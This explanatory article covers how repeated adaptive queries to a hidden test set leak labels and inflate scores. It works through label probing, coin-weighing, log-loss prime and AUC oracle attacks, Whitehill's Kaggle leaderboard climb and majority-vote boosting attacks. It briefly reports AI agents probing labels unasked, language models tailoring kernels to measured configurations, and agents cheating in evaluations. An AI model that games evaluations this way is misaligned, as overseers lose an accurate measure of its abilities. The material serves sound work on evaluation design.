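# How repeated adaptive queries reveal a hidden test set, and why checking each answer alone misses it

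## Hidden test sets, scoring services and repeated submissions

A hidden test set is a collection of examples whose correct answers the organisers of an evaluation keep secret. Developers submit their method's predictions, and the organisers report how many were correct. They keep the answers secret because a program that had stored them could get full marks, just as a student with the answer sheet can get full marks without knowing the subject.

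Commercial competitions, academic benchmarks and public bodies all test this way. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) recently launched *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a programme that runs volunteers' AI models on data the developers have never seen. The first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics data and video events, and NIST will score the submissions and post the results.

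### What goes in and what comes back

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes the usual arrangement in a machine-learning competition. The organisers split their data into a training set and a test set. They publish the training set with the correct answer, or label, for every example, and the test set without its labels. A submission is a list of guessed labels, one per test example. In other evaluations, the submitter hands over a trained model or code, and the organisers run it themselves.

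Suppose a test set covers 1,000 hospital patients, and the task is to predict whether each patient returned to hospital within a month. The submitter sees the patients' records but not the outcomes. A submission is a list of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. The scoring service compares the list with the true outcomes and returns the accuracy, say 71.2%. The submitter now knows that 712 predictions were right, but not which ones. The score can take only 1,001 values, while there are 2^1000 possible lists of outcomes, so this score still leaves an astronomical number of possible lists.

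The holdout is the 1,000 patients and their true outcomes. A query is one submission and the answer to it, and the transcript is the full sequence of answers a submitter has received.

### Measured score and true score

The 71.2% is a measured score, the submission's accuracy on these 1,000 patients. Few people need predictions for these particular patients, since their outcomes are already on file. A hospital wants to know the true score, which is the average accuracy the same method would have over the whole population from which the organisers drew the holdout.

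Statisticians have several names for these two quantities. Blum and Hardt use "empirical loss" and "true loss", which measure errors instead of successes. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". In its data on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of language models differed significantly in accuracy on the benchmark's own questions but not in estimated accuracy on the wider population of similar questions.

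How far apart can the two scores be? For a submission fixed in advance there is a clean answer, which Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963. Suppose the submitter settles on a method of prediction before learning anything from the holdout, and the organisers draw the n test items independently from the population. Each item is then like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "correct" with probability equal to the true score. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of n such tosses can stray:

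P( |measured score − true score| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin that holds with at least 95% probability:

ε = √( ln(40) / 2n )

The margin is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 items and 1.4 points for 10,000. Ten times as much data narrows it only by a factor of about three, because the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. At an accuracy near 71%, the textbook normal approximation gives a margin of about 2.8 points for 1,000 items. But Hoeffding's margin can be calculated without knowing how the method works or how accurate it is.

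Sending many submissions weakens this guarantee only slightly, provided the submitter fixed them all in advance. With k submissions, the chance that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most k times the chance for a single one, so Blum and Hardt's version of the bound has 2k where the formula above has 2. On 1,000 items, increasing the number of submissions from 1 to 100 widens the margin from 4.3 to 6.4 points.

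### When answers shape the next submission

Few submitters decide all their submissions in advance. Suppose submission A scores 69.8%, and submission B, which treats older patients differently, scores 71.2%. The submitter keeps B's treatment of age and builds submission C on it. Age may really matter in the way B assumes, or these thousand patients may happen to include a few who suit B. If A and B disagree about 200 patients and are equally accurate in general, chance alone produces a gap at least this large (14 patients), in either direction, about a third of the time. C keeps B's treatment of age whether B's lead came from a real improvement, chance or a mixture of both.

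The mathematics fails where it applies Hoeffding's inequality to C, because the inequality assumes a method that stays fixed while the sample varies. If the organisers had drawn a different thousand patients from the same population, the submitter would still have sent A and B, but the scores would have been different, possibly with the order reversed, and the submitter would then have sent a different C. The patients are still independent draws from the population, but C depends on which patients were drawn.

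A query is adaptive when the submitter chooses the submission in the light of earlier answers. In Blum and Hardt's notation the submission at step t is

f_t = 𝒜(f_1, R_1, …, f_{t−1}, R_{t−1})

where the R's are the scores so far and 𝒜 is whatever procedure the submitter follows, be it a formula or a hunch. Since each R depends on the holdout, so does f_t. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, puts the break at the moment a team modifies its model because of a score it has seen.

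Multiplying by k no longer gives a valid bound, because the k submissions are not fixed in advance. The first answer has 1,001 possible values, and each could lead to a different second submission, so there are about a million possible third submissions. *Guilt Free Data Reuse* calls this an implicit multiple-comparisons problem: the submitter sends only a few submissions, but the bound must also account for all those that other data would have prompted. A fresh holdout for every query would restore the original guarantee, but the data required would grow in proportion to the number of queries. In the hospital example, 100 submissions would require 100,000 patients.

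Smith and Ullman (2025), in *Lecture 24*, illustrate the worst case with labels that are coin tosses, so every method has a true score of 50%. With 1,000 items and 100 queries, a submitter who combines earlier submissions according to their scores gets a measured score about 10 points too high. The margin for 100 submissions fixed in advance was 6.4 points, which was meant to cover even the largest error among them.

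After adaptive queries, Hoeffding's margin, taken at face value, no longer bounds the error in a score, but the error may still be small. Smith and Ullman's submitter exploits the scores as hard as possible, unlike ordinary developers. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) study AI agents that edit training code, train a model, query a validation set and then decide what to try next. They accept that the gap between measured and true score can in principle become large under such a loop, but they start from the observation that years of benchmark reuse have produced surprisingly little overfitting.

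The uncertainty is greatest where the holdout is small and the queries are many. For example, the organisers of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, used the same 100 hidden tasks in four competitions between 2020 and 2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) estimates that participants received some 10,000 scores from those tasks. Hoeffding's margin would be 13.6 points even for one submission fixed in advance, and even if the 100 tasks were a random sample. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report on the last of the four competitions, says each score can reveal "a tiny but non-zero amount of information" about the hidden tasks. The successor benchmark has separate hidden sets for intermediate and final scores, with 120 tasks in each according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

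### What a sequence of answers can give away

Individual labels are the most concrete thing that can leak. If the submitter changes the prediction for one patient from no to yes and the accuracy rises from 71.2% to 71.3%, that patient returned to hospital. Some scores reveal more per query than accuracy does. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) uses log-loss, which depends on how much probability the submitter placed on each correct label. Its procedure recovers a batch of m labels with each submission, so recovering n labels takes n/m submissions, rounded up. The submitter's leaderboard position usually improves in the process.

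A submitter can also get a measured score above the submission's true score without being sure of a single label. In Smith and Ullman's coin-toss example, a measured score of 60% means that a typical prediction has a 60% chance of being right, compared with 50% for blind guessing. This gives the submitter very little information about any one item, but over 1,000 items it adds ten points to the leaderboard score. Adaptive overfitting is this rise of the measured score above the true score, caused by submissions shaped by earlier answers.

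Besides the labels, a submitter can work out the scoring rule and the test conditions by varying the submissions and watching the results, since both affect the service's answers. The service in the hospital example might count a missed readmission double, ignore patients under 65, or return only "pass" above some undisclosed mark. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, found a version of this in automated programming. Language models wrote small programs for graphics processors, and a loop kept each new program only if it beat the best so far on a fixed set of test configurations. The feedback listed the speed reached on each configuration, so the conditions were partly disclosed.

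In one task, a parameter was 2 in every measured configuration. The winning program had a fast path for the value 2 and ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting program on the measured cases. On a configuration that the loop never measured, where the parameter was 3, it ran 0.90 times as fast as the starting program. Across two suites of tasks, 16 of 53 wins failed to carry over to an unmeasured configuration. Gallego attributes nine of the 16 to this sort of tailoring and considers two harmless because the hardware left no room for a speed-up.

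### Secrecy of the data and meaning of the score

These leaks harm both the secrecy of the data and the meaning of the score. If a submitter works out which patients returned to hospital, that breaches confidentiality regardless of what happens to the competition. The leaks also affect how the score should be read, because people take it as an estimate of the true score when it may no longer be one.

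Leaked test outcomes and misleading scores can each occur without the other. If a submitter recovers fifty outcomes and then submits a model finished before the probing began, fifty records are no longer secret, but the model's score is as valid as it would have been without the probing. The coin-toss submitter gets a badly misleading score while learning almost nothing about any particular item. Gallego's programs revealed nothing confidential, but their measured speeds were still a poor guide to their speed elsewhere.

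The harms also differ in how far they spread. Once a submitter recovers a label, the disclosure can't be undone, and the submitter can share the label with people who have never sent a query. An inflated score affects only one line of submissions, and a fresh sample of patients would expose it. An organiser who worries mainly about confidentiality will therefore want to limit what anyone can learn about a single record. If the organiser only needs a trustworthy ranking, a weak hint about each of a thousand records may be the greater danger.

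### Contamination and break-ins

Contamination, one of two better-known problems with similar symptoms, occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Hiding the test set is the standard precaution, and NIST says it sequesters its data for this reason. However, hiding the test set does not protect against adaptive queries. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that feedback alone causes the loss of independence, even when the test set is hidden and the training data contains no test examples.

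The other problem is interference with the test itself. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST, has searched the logs of its own evaluations for cheating by AI agents. It recommends, among other things, restricting internet access so that agents cannot look up solutions, and preventing agents from editing the files that determine their score. These rules are sensible, but a submitter can follow them all and still send a thousand adaptive queries, using only the interface the organisers provide and learning about the test set from the answers they chose to give.

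The submitter also doesn't need to intend any harm. Gallego did not prompt any of the models to game the test, and the loop around them only kept the faster program. Hardt's competitors are trying to improve, tweaking an approach after a good score and dropping it after a bad one. Changing one patient's prediction to read off the outcome can produce the same file as changing it because of a new idea about that patient. Per-query review, which judges each submission by itself, therefore has very little evidence to tell them apart.

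## How changes in a score reveal individual test labels

Label probing means changing chosen predictions and inferring the correct labels from the change in the score. If two submissions are scored against the same hidden labels and differ in only one prediction, that prediction accounts for the whole difference in score.

Suppose the first submission for the 1,000 hospital patients predicts "no" for all of them and scores 82.0%. The submitter can already tell from this score that 180 patients returned to hospital and 820 did not. The submitter then changes the first patient's prediction to "yes". Accuracy rises to 82.1% if that patient returned and falls to 81.9% if not. The submitter keeps the change if the score rose, undoes it if the score fell, and moves on to the next patient.

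One baseline query and one query per patient make n + 1 queries, or 1,001 here. The submitter can skip the last query, because the baseline score and the other 999 labels already determine the last label. The measured score rises by 0.1 percentage points with each returning patient identified and ends at 100%. Nobody has trained a model, and the finished list of answers can't predict whether a new patient will return. Some AI agents have since probed labels this way without being asked.

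The probes need not be adaptive. A submitter could write all the files in advance, each differing from the baseline in one prediction, and every score would be a valid measurement of its file. The submitter then makes one adaptive query, a final submission assembled from what those scores revealed, which is enough to raise the measured score to 100%.

### How much one accuracy figure can carry

Label probing takes a thousand queries, which is a lot, and it uses only a small part of the information each score could carry. An accuracy score with 1,001 possible values can carry up to log₂(1,001) bits, just under 10. But a submitter who changes one prediction already knows that the score will move up or down by 0.001, so the new score carries at most one bit.

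The same count gives a minimum number of queries for any method. To identify the correct list among the 2^1000 possibilities with certainty, the submitter needs each list to produce a different transcript. With k queries there are at most 1,001^k transcripts. A hundred queries allow about 2^997, which is too few, so the submitter needs at least 101, even if it uses earlier scores to choose each query.

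This minimum assumes that the submitter starts out knowing nothing about the answers, and partial knowledge lowers it. For example, once the baseline has shown that exactly 180 patients returned, only about 2^675 lists remain possible.

### Weighing several patients at once

To get closer to the floor, the submitter has to change many predictions at a time. Suppose the submitter chooses a group of g patients and switches their predictions from "no" to "yes", and r of those patients really returned. The number of correct predictions changes by r − (g − r), so each such query lets the submitter solve for r.

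Mathematicians call this the coin-weighing problem. Some of n coins are counterfeit, with a known weight that differs from that of the genuine coins. The task is to identify every counterfeit in as few weighings as possible, using a spring scale that gives the total weight of any set of coins. Bshouty, in *Optimal Algorithms for the Coin Weighing Problem with a Spring Scale*, traces the problem to a 1960 puzzle about five coins and notes that it is equivalent to the board game Mastermind played with two colours.

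A case with four patients, A to D, shows where the saving comes from. Three queries are enough:

- count the returns among A, B and D;
- count the returns among A, C and D;
- count the returns among B, C and D.

The sum of the three counts is odd exactly when D returned, because D is in all three counts and A, B and C are each in two. If the counts are 2, 2 and 1, the sum is 5, so D returned. Subtracting D from each count leaves 1 for A and B together, 1 for A and C, and 0 for B and C, so A is the only other patient who returned. Testing all 1,000 patients this way in groups of four takes 751 queries, including the baseline.

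Larger groups save more weighings. When all the weighings are fixed in advance, the minimum number needed approaches 2n/log₂(n) as n grows. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *The Exact Asymptotic Constant in the Metric Dimension of Jaccard Space*, credits the lower bound to Erdős and Rényi and the matching constructions to Lindström and, independently, to Cantor and Mills, all in the 1960s. The factor of 2 arises because the counts cluster around the middle. If each of 1,000 outcomes is a coin toss, the number of correct predictions is nearly always within about 50 of 500. An answer therefore carries only about half of log₂(n) bits, plus a small constant.

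For 1,000 patients, the formula gives about 200 queries, but it applies to large n, and the exact minimum at this size is uncertain. Kjos-Hanssen's explicit lower bound is 180. Lindström's method, as Kjos-Hanssen describes it, handles 1,002 items with 252 weighings, and the baseline query brings the total to 253. At five submissions a day, 253 queries take 51 days, compared with 201 days for one patient at a time.

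Bshouty points out that a computer can also recover the labels from the answers in polynomial time. When submitters choose each weighing based on earlier answers, the only lower bound Bshouty gives is the information-theoretic one, about 100 weighings here. Bshouty's adaptive method uses a known number of counterfeits. For 180 returns among 1,000 patients, the leading term in the number of weighings it needs is about 119, although the correction terms are not small at this scale.

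### Log-loss gives each label its own weight

Accuracy counts every patient equally, so the submitter needs overlapping groups to tell one patient from another. Log-loss removes this difficulty. The submission gives a probability for each patient instead of a yes or no. The loss on one patient is −ln(p), where p is the probability the submission gave to the actual outcome. The score L is the average loss over all n patients, and lower is better. If the submitter chooses a different probability for each patient, each label changes the average by a different amount.

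The algebra is easiest in odds. If the submission gives patient i a probability of returning of v/(1 + v), the odds are v to 1. A patient who returned then contributes v/(1 + v) to the product of all the probabilities, and one who did not contributes 1/(1 + v). Since e^(−nL) is that product,

e^(−nL) × (1 + v₁)(1 + v₂)…(1 + vₙ) = the product of the v's of the patients who returned

The submitter chose the v's and receives L, so they know the left-hand side. In *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021) set the v's to different prime numbers. Every whole number has only one prime factorisation, so the product identifies the patients.

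Their example has five items with odds of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, or probabilities of 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12. The service returns a log-loss of ln(2304/55)/5, about 0.747. The product of the (1 + v) terms is 3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12 = 6,912, and multiplying it by 55/2304 gives 165. Since 165 = 3 × 5 × 11, this single query reveals that the second, third and fifth items are labeled "yes" and the other two "no".

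Powers of two can replace the primes. *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues, 2020) also uses odds of 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, each the square of the one before. The product is then a power of two, and the binary digits of its exponent give the labels. An exponent of 13, which is 1 + 4 + 8, means that the first, third and fourth items are "yes".

The algebra works for a test set of any size, so one exact log-loss score can in principle reveal every label. This is consistent with the earlier counting argument because an exact real number can have unlimited digits. For the 1,000 patients, the score would have to distinguish 2^1000 possible sets of labels, which takes at least 302 decimal digits.

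### A perfect score without a classifier

Real leaderboards show only a few digits, so Whitehill worked in small batches. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* starts with an example of two items and three possible labels. The submission gives the first item's labels probabilities of e^−2, e^−1 and the remainder, and the second item's e^−8, e^−4 and the remainder. Log-loss is the average of the two items' losses, so if it is 3, the losses must add up to 6. The only possible losses that do so are 2 for the first item and 4 for the second, so the first item has its first label and the second item has its second.

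In a full-size test set, each submission has three parts. Items whose labels the submitter already knows get a probability of almost 1 on the right label and add almost nothing to the loss. Items the submitter hasn't tested yet get equal probabilities, 1/3 each for three classes, and add ln 3 each, whatever their labels. The m items being tested get the specially chosen probabilities. Subtracting the known contributions from n × L gives the loss from those m items, and a computer tries all 3^m combinations of labels to find the one that matches it.

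Whitehill tried this on the first stage of a real contest that Kaggle, a competition platform, ran in May and June 2017. Entrants had to build a classifier to sort images of the cervix into three categories, to help choose a treatment for women at risk of cancer. Each entrant could submit up to five times a day and see the log-loss over all 512 test images.

The first two queries probed one label each, to check the code. The next 30 probed four labels each, and the rest probed six. The score did not improve every time, because a batch sometimes put a tiny probability on the correct label, and one such image could add more than 0.05 to the average log-loss. But every batch revealed its labels, and after 98 rounds Whitehill had recovered all 512 labels and reached a log-loss of 0.00000.

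That put the entry fourth out of 848. Several other entries also scored 0.00000, whether honestly or not. Kaggle apparently ranked ties by submission time, according to *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*. Whitehill never trained a classifier or downloaded the training images.

Kaggle meant the first stage mainly to inform entrants, and the $100,000 prize depended on a larger second test set. The original 512 images made up a quarter of that set. Whitehill submitted a probability of 1/3 for every category on the other three quarters, and the entry fell to 225th. The larger test set reduced the benefit of probing but didn't eliminate it. The entry used no knowledge of cervical images, yet it finished ahead of more than 600 competitors because the probed images also counted towards the final result.

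### When the service scores only part of the test set

More often, a competition calculates the running score on a fixed subset of the test items and does not disclose which ones. When the score is accuracy, this hardly hinders a label probe, because changing the prediction for an item outside the subset leaves the score unchanged. The submitter learns that the item does not count and moves on to another.

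Whitehill worked out a longer procedure for log-loss. The submitter assigns equal probabilities to the three labels for every item except one. If the log-loss differs from ln 3, that item belongs to the scored subset. If a quarter of the items are scored, finding one takes about four attempts. The size of the difference reveals how many items the subset contains, because one item moves an average over 500 less than an average over 100. The submitter then probes in batches as before, but with four possibilities per item (the three labels and "not scored"). The submitter's leaderboard position does not improve until the end, when they enter all the recovered labels at once.

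Whitehill tested this in simulation, with 2,048 items of which the service scored 512. The share of labels it recovered correctly depended heavily on how many decimals the service reported:

| Decimals in the reported log-loss | Labels recovered correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% |
| 3 | 59.4% |
| 4 | 78.7% |
| 5 | 93.6% |

Blind guessing among three classes would get 33.3%. The estimate of the subset's size was often wrong, and this did surprisingly little damage.

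### Ranking scores

Many contests with yes-or-no labels use AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which measures how well a submission ranks the items. Among all pairs of one patient who returned and one who did not, AUC is the fraction in which the submission gave the higher probability to the one who returned. Only the order of the probabilities matters, so submitters gain nothing by choosing peculiar values, although they do with log-loss.

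A single score can reveal every label in a very small test set. Whitehill (2015), in *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*, gives an example with four items, guesses of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, and an AUC of exactly 0.75. Four items can form either three or four pairs of one "yes" and one "no" item, and an AUC of 0.75 is impossible with three. So there are two "yes" items and two "no" items, with one pair in the wrong order. Only one labelling fits, with "yes" for the first and third items. A perfect AUC of 1 would have revealed less, because three labellings produce it.

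On larger sets, a submitter whose ranking is already accurate can be sure of the labels at both ends of the ranking. In Whitehill's example, the set has 55 positive and 45 negative items, and the ranking has an AUC of 0.985. The submitter must know both counts. Of the 2,475 pairs of one positive and one negative item, about 37 are in the wrong order. If any of the seven lowest-ranked items were positive, at least 38 negatives would rank above it, and each would form a wrongly ordered pair with it. That is more than 37, so all seven must be negative. By the same reasoning, the top 17 are positive.

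The labels in the middle of the ranking stay hidden. Whitehill proved that the number of labellings compatible with a given AUC grows exponentially with the size of the test set. For 1,000 items and an AUC of 0.752, the proof implies more than 10^43 possible labellings. One AUC score therefore cannot reveal all the labels the way one exact log-loss score can.

More queries do reveal the labels. Whitehill (2019), in *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-Truth*, showed how pairs of queries narrow the possibilities until every label is certain. Aggarwal and colleagues found that this takes at most 2n queries, or 2,000 for the hospital.

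Two submissions are enough to reveal one label. The first ranks one patient below all the others, and the second ranks that patient above all the others, with the rest in the same order. If the patient returned, the second submission correctly orders every pair the AUC counts that includes that patient, so the AUC rises. If the patient did not return, it gets all those pairs wrong, and the AUC falls. If 180 of 1,000 patients returned, the AUC would rise by about 0.0056 or fall by about 0.0012, and a leaderboard with four decimals would show either change.

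The 2n figure is an upper limit and seems far from the best possible. With 500 patients of each kind, an AUC has 250,001 possible values, so it can carry up to about 18 bits, nearly twice as many as an accuracy score.

### Rounding, noise and limited precision

Rounding reduces the information in each answer, but it does not necessarily hide individual labels. Suppose a service has 10,000 patients and shows accuracy to a tenth of a percentage point. Changing one prediction moves the accuracy by a hundredth of a point, which is usually too little to change the display. The submitter therefore changes one prediction after another, keeping every change, until the display drops from 71.3% to 71.2%. Exactly 7,124 predictions are then right, one short of the number that rounds up to 71.3%. Reaching this point typically takes about a dozen queries, because most changes make a correct prediction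 wrong and the count has to fall by at most ten. Each further query then reveals a label, because the display returns to 71.3% only if the changed prediction is now correct.

With log-loss, rounding limits the size of the batch. In the Kaggle contest, a score shown to five decimals could be off by 0.000005. Because the score was an average over 512 images, this meant an error of about 0.0004 in the average loss of a six-image batch. Whitehill searched about 10,000 random sets of probabilities and found one in which any two combinations of labels gave losses at least 0.0015 apart, so the combination with the loss closest to the measured one was always correct. For seven images, Whitehill found no set with a gap wider than 0.0001, which was smaller than the rounding error.

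These gaps have a maximum size because services usually don't accept probabilities below some minimum, such as 10^−15. Each image can then contribute a loss of at most about 34.5, and all 3^m combinations have to fit within that range.

The numerical precision of the submitter's own computer also limits how many labels one query can reveal. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, the prime-number method of Aggarwal and colleagues recovered every label from one query for lists of up to 10 items, but never for lists of more than 47. On 25,000 film reviews, one query got 48.9% of the labels right, no better than chance. Splitting the reviews across 5,000 queries recovered every label and took about 50 milliseconds of computing.

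They did not try to minimise the number of queries. The 2020 paper gives a much lower figure, one query for every 90 labels, but this is an estimate of capacity based on how many combined values a 15-digit log-loss and a 15-digit AUC could take. The paper does not demonstrate recovery at that rate.

Noise in the answers, whether accidental or added as a defence, has a similar effect to rounding. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) shows that when each answer can be off by up to τ in either direction, one query identifies all the labels if and only if the exact scores of any two labellings are at least 2τ apart. If two scores are closer than that, the same noisy answer could have come from either labelling.

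In theory, a submitter can overcome any amount of noise by choosing more extreme probabilities, which push the scores further apart. But the odds have to grow doubly exponentially with the number of labels, which quickly becomes impractical. Aggarwal and colleagues proved that this growth is unavoidable for any method that uses a single query.

With a minimum probability of 10^−15, one label can shift the average log-loss on the 1,000 patients by at most 0.0345. That label can still be read from one answer with noise of up to 0.01 either way, but not with noise of up to 0.02. Squared error is easier to protect because one label can shift its average by at most 0.001.

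Within these limits, noise mostly raises the number of queries needed. In simulations by Aggarwal and colleagues, one query recovered every label in lists of up to 12 items when the noise was 0.01, but only up to 6 items when it was 1, which is about as large as the log-loss. With several queries, they recovered complete lists at every noise level they tried.

*Reconstructing Test Labels* reports similar results from later experiments on the survival records of 2,201 *Titanic* passengers, using a less common measure called Itakura–Saito loss. Aggarwal and colleagues needed about 220 queries when the noise was 0.0001 and about 1,100 when it was 1. Coin weighing also works even when the scale has some error, and *Algorithms for the Coin Weighing Problems with the Presence of Noise* (Bshouty and Mazzawi, 2011) gives a polynomial-time method for that case.

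All these methods require control over the prediction for each item. A submitter who uploads a list of predictions already has that control. For services that run a model instead, Aggarwal and colleagues propose adding layers to a neural network that ignore the input and output a prearranged prediction. But if the network gives the same output for every patient, an averaged score can reveal only how many patients have each label. To single out one patient, the model has to identify that patient's record, which is easy if the organisers have published the records and kept only the outcomes secret. If the records are secret too, the submitter can still change the predictions for a group, such as everyone over 80, and find out how many of them returned.

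## How many small leaks add up to a false score

A submitter who only wants a high score needs just slight hints about many labels, not the certainty that label probing gives. The service's scores on random guesses provide these hints.

### A majority vote of random guesses

Suppose a holdout has 10,000 patients and the submitter knows nothing about any of them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Toss a coin for every patient to make a list of 10,000 random predictions, and repeat this until there are 1,000 lists.
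2. Submit all 1,000 lists and write down their scores.
3. Reverse every list that scored below 50%, turning each "yes" into "no" and each "no" into "yes". A list that scored 49.3% would now score 50.7%.
4. For each patient, submit the prediction that most of the 1,000 lists now contain.

The final list scores about 60%, but its true score is 50%. The coin tosses have nothing to do with the patients' records, so a vote of coin tosses about a new patient is right half the time.

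Blum and Hardt call this the boosting attack, after a family of machine-learning methods that combine many weak predictors into a strong one. Hardt has also called it "wacky boosting". In their version, the submitter throws away the lists that scored below half instead of reversing them. About 500 lists are left to vote, and the final score is about 57%.

The size of the rise follows from two short calculations. A random list is right about each patient with probability 1/2, so its score averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n) for n patients. For 10,000 patients that is half a percentage point. A normally distributed quantity lies on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean. Reversing the poor lists puts them all on the upper side, so their average lead over 50% is

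δ = √(2/π) × 1/(2√n) = 1/√(2πn)

This is 0.4 points for 10,000 patients. A typical list is therefore right about any one patient with a probability of 50.4%.

The other calculation concerns the vote on one patient. Count +1 for each list that is right about the patient and −1 for each list that is wrong. Over k lists, the total has a mean of 2kδ and a standard deviation of almost exactly √k. The mean is therefore z = 2δ√k = √(2k/πn) standard deviations above zero, and the majority is right whenever the total is positive. For small z, the probability of this is about 1/2 + z/√(2π), which gives

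measured score ≈ 1/2 + (1/π) × √(k/n)

With k = 1,000 submissions and n = 10,000 items, √(k/n) is 0.316, and dividing by π gives 0.10, a rise of ten percentage points. Smith and Ullman's coin-toss example had the same ratio, with 100 submissions and 1,000 items, so the rise there was also ten points.

Keeping only the best of the 1,000 lists would raise the score much less than the vote does, because the vote pools the luck of all the lists. The luckiest of 1,000 random lists is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above average, which is a score of 51.6%.

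Blum and Hardt ran their version of the attack on 12,000 random labels, of which the leaderboard scored 4,000. The submitter does not need to know which 4,000 count. The final list of guesses did far better than chance on the scored labels and stayed near 50% on the other 8,000. Rounding the scores to five decimals, as Kaggle did, does not prevent this, because the attack only requires scores accurate to within about 1/√n, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels.

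A submitter can do slightly better by giving more weight to the lists whose scores were furthest from 50%. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) that a weighting of this kind is the best way to combine random lists when the submitter decides each item separately. For 1,000 lists and 10,000 patients, it raises the final score from about 60% to about 62%. They also note that common methods of combining models produce a similar result. A competitor who averages their own highest-scoring submissions is doing something similar, although with real models some of the gain may be genuine.

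### One adaptive submission is enough

As with label probing, the submitter can prepare every submission except the last in advance. Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 submissions fixed in advance is 2.3 points, and the final list exceeds it by a factor of four.

*Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) measures adaptivity in rounds, where a round is a batch of queries that do not depend on one another's answers. The majority vote takes two rounds, and more would not help much. Acharya and Suresh (2019) proved in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* that queries fixed in advance, followed by one adaptive submission, can raise the measured score as far as any strategy can, up to logarithmic factors. So a competition that made everyone send their first 1,000 submissions in a single batch, before releasing any scores, would still be open to this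 attack.

The following table compares the rise above 50%, in percentage points, on 10,000 items with coin-toss labels:

| Random lists | Best single list | 95% margin for lists fixed in advance | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 28.8 |

With ten lists, the vote scores barely better than the best single list. Its typical gain in score passes the margin at about 36 lists and keeps growing with more lists.

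The worst error among k submissions fixed in advance grows in proportion to √(log k / n). Blum and Hardt proved that no scoring method can improve on this rate, even when nobody adapts. With adaptive submissions and exact scores, the worst error grows in proportion to √(k/n). Doubling the error therefore takes four times as many submissions in the adaptive case, but requires raising k to the fourth power in the fixed case. Starting from 100 submissions, that means 400 adaptive submissions or 100 million fixed ones.

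At these rates, an organiser who wants to keep the error below a chosen level needs a holdout that grows in proportion to log k if the k submissions are fixed in advance, and in proportion to k if they are adaptive and the service reports exact scores.

### Voting between two good models

A score of 60% would not win many competitions, so a submitter who wants to top a leaderboard has to start from something better than random guesses. Allouah and Duchi started with two good language models and used random rules to choose which model answers each question. Where both models are right or both are wrong, the choice doesn't affect the score. Where only one is right, the choice works like a yes-or-no label, and a majority vote of the better-scoring rules will pick the right model more than half the time.

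They tested this on records from four public multi-task benchmarks. The records already contained each model's result on every question, so scoring tens of thousands of these combinations didn't require running a model. They split the questions into a set that the attack could query repeatedly and a set they held back until the end. As before, the only adaptive submission was the last one.

The simulated leaderboards published only some scores. One version published an overall score only when it was a new record. The other published a submission's score on each task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The attack made 2,048 submissions per run on one benchmark and 32,768 per run on the others, with 250 runs on each benchmark.

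With task-by-task scores, the final combination beat all the genuine models on the reused questions in 95% of trials on average. With only overall records, it did so in 49% of trials, ranging from 0.8% on one benchmark to 76% on another. It never came first on the held-back questions in either case.

Task-by-task scores are more dangerous because a submission that sets no overall record can still be the best at some mixture of tasks, and the leaderboard then reveals another answer. Allouah and Duchi proved that when users can weight the tasks as they like, the holdout needed for reliable results grows exponentially with the number of tasks, up to the size needed to answer every adaptive query accurately. They leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary development. A developer who wanted a better model would have little reason to submit thousands of random mixtures of two old models.

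### Why more answer classes weaken the attack

So far every item has had two possible answers. With more answer classes, the scores of random lists vary less. If there are m equally likely answers, a random list gets about one item in m right, and its score has a standard deviation of about 1/√(mn). On 10,000 items, the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points for two classes, 0.3 for ten and 0.03 for 1,000. Each score therefore gives a weaker hint about the answers. The votes are weaker too, because only about one list in m has the right answer for a given item, and the rest are spread over the wrong answers.

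Feldman and colleagues proved an upper limit for a submitter who starts out knowing nothing about the labels. Leaving out constants, k queries can raise the measured score by at most

max( √(k·log n / (mn)), k·log n / n )

The left-hand term applies while k is below roughly n/m, where the same rise takes at least about m/2 times as many queries with m classes as with two. The number of queries grows faster with m than the number of bits needed to name a class, which is log₂(m). With ten classes, a label takes 3.3 bits instead of one, but the same rise takes at least about five times as many queries. When k is above n/m, the right-hand term applies, and each additional correct item takes about one query, ignoring the logarithm.

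The voting attack that Feldman and colleagues analysed fell short of this limit, raising the score only in proportion to √(k/(m²n)). They left the gap as an open problem. Acharya and Suresh closed the gap, up to logarithmic factors, by replacing the random lists with lists that give the same label to a whole group of items.

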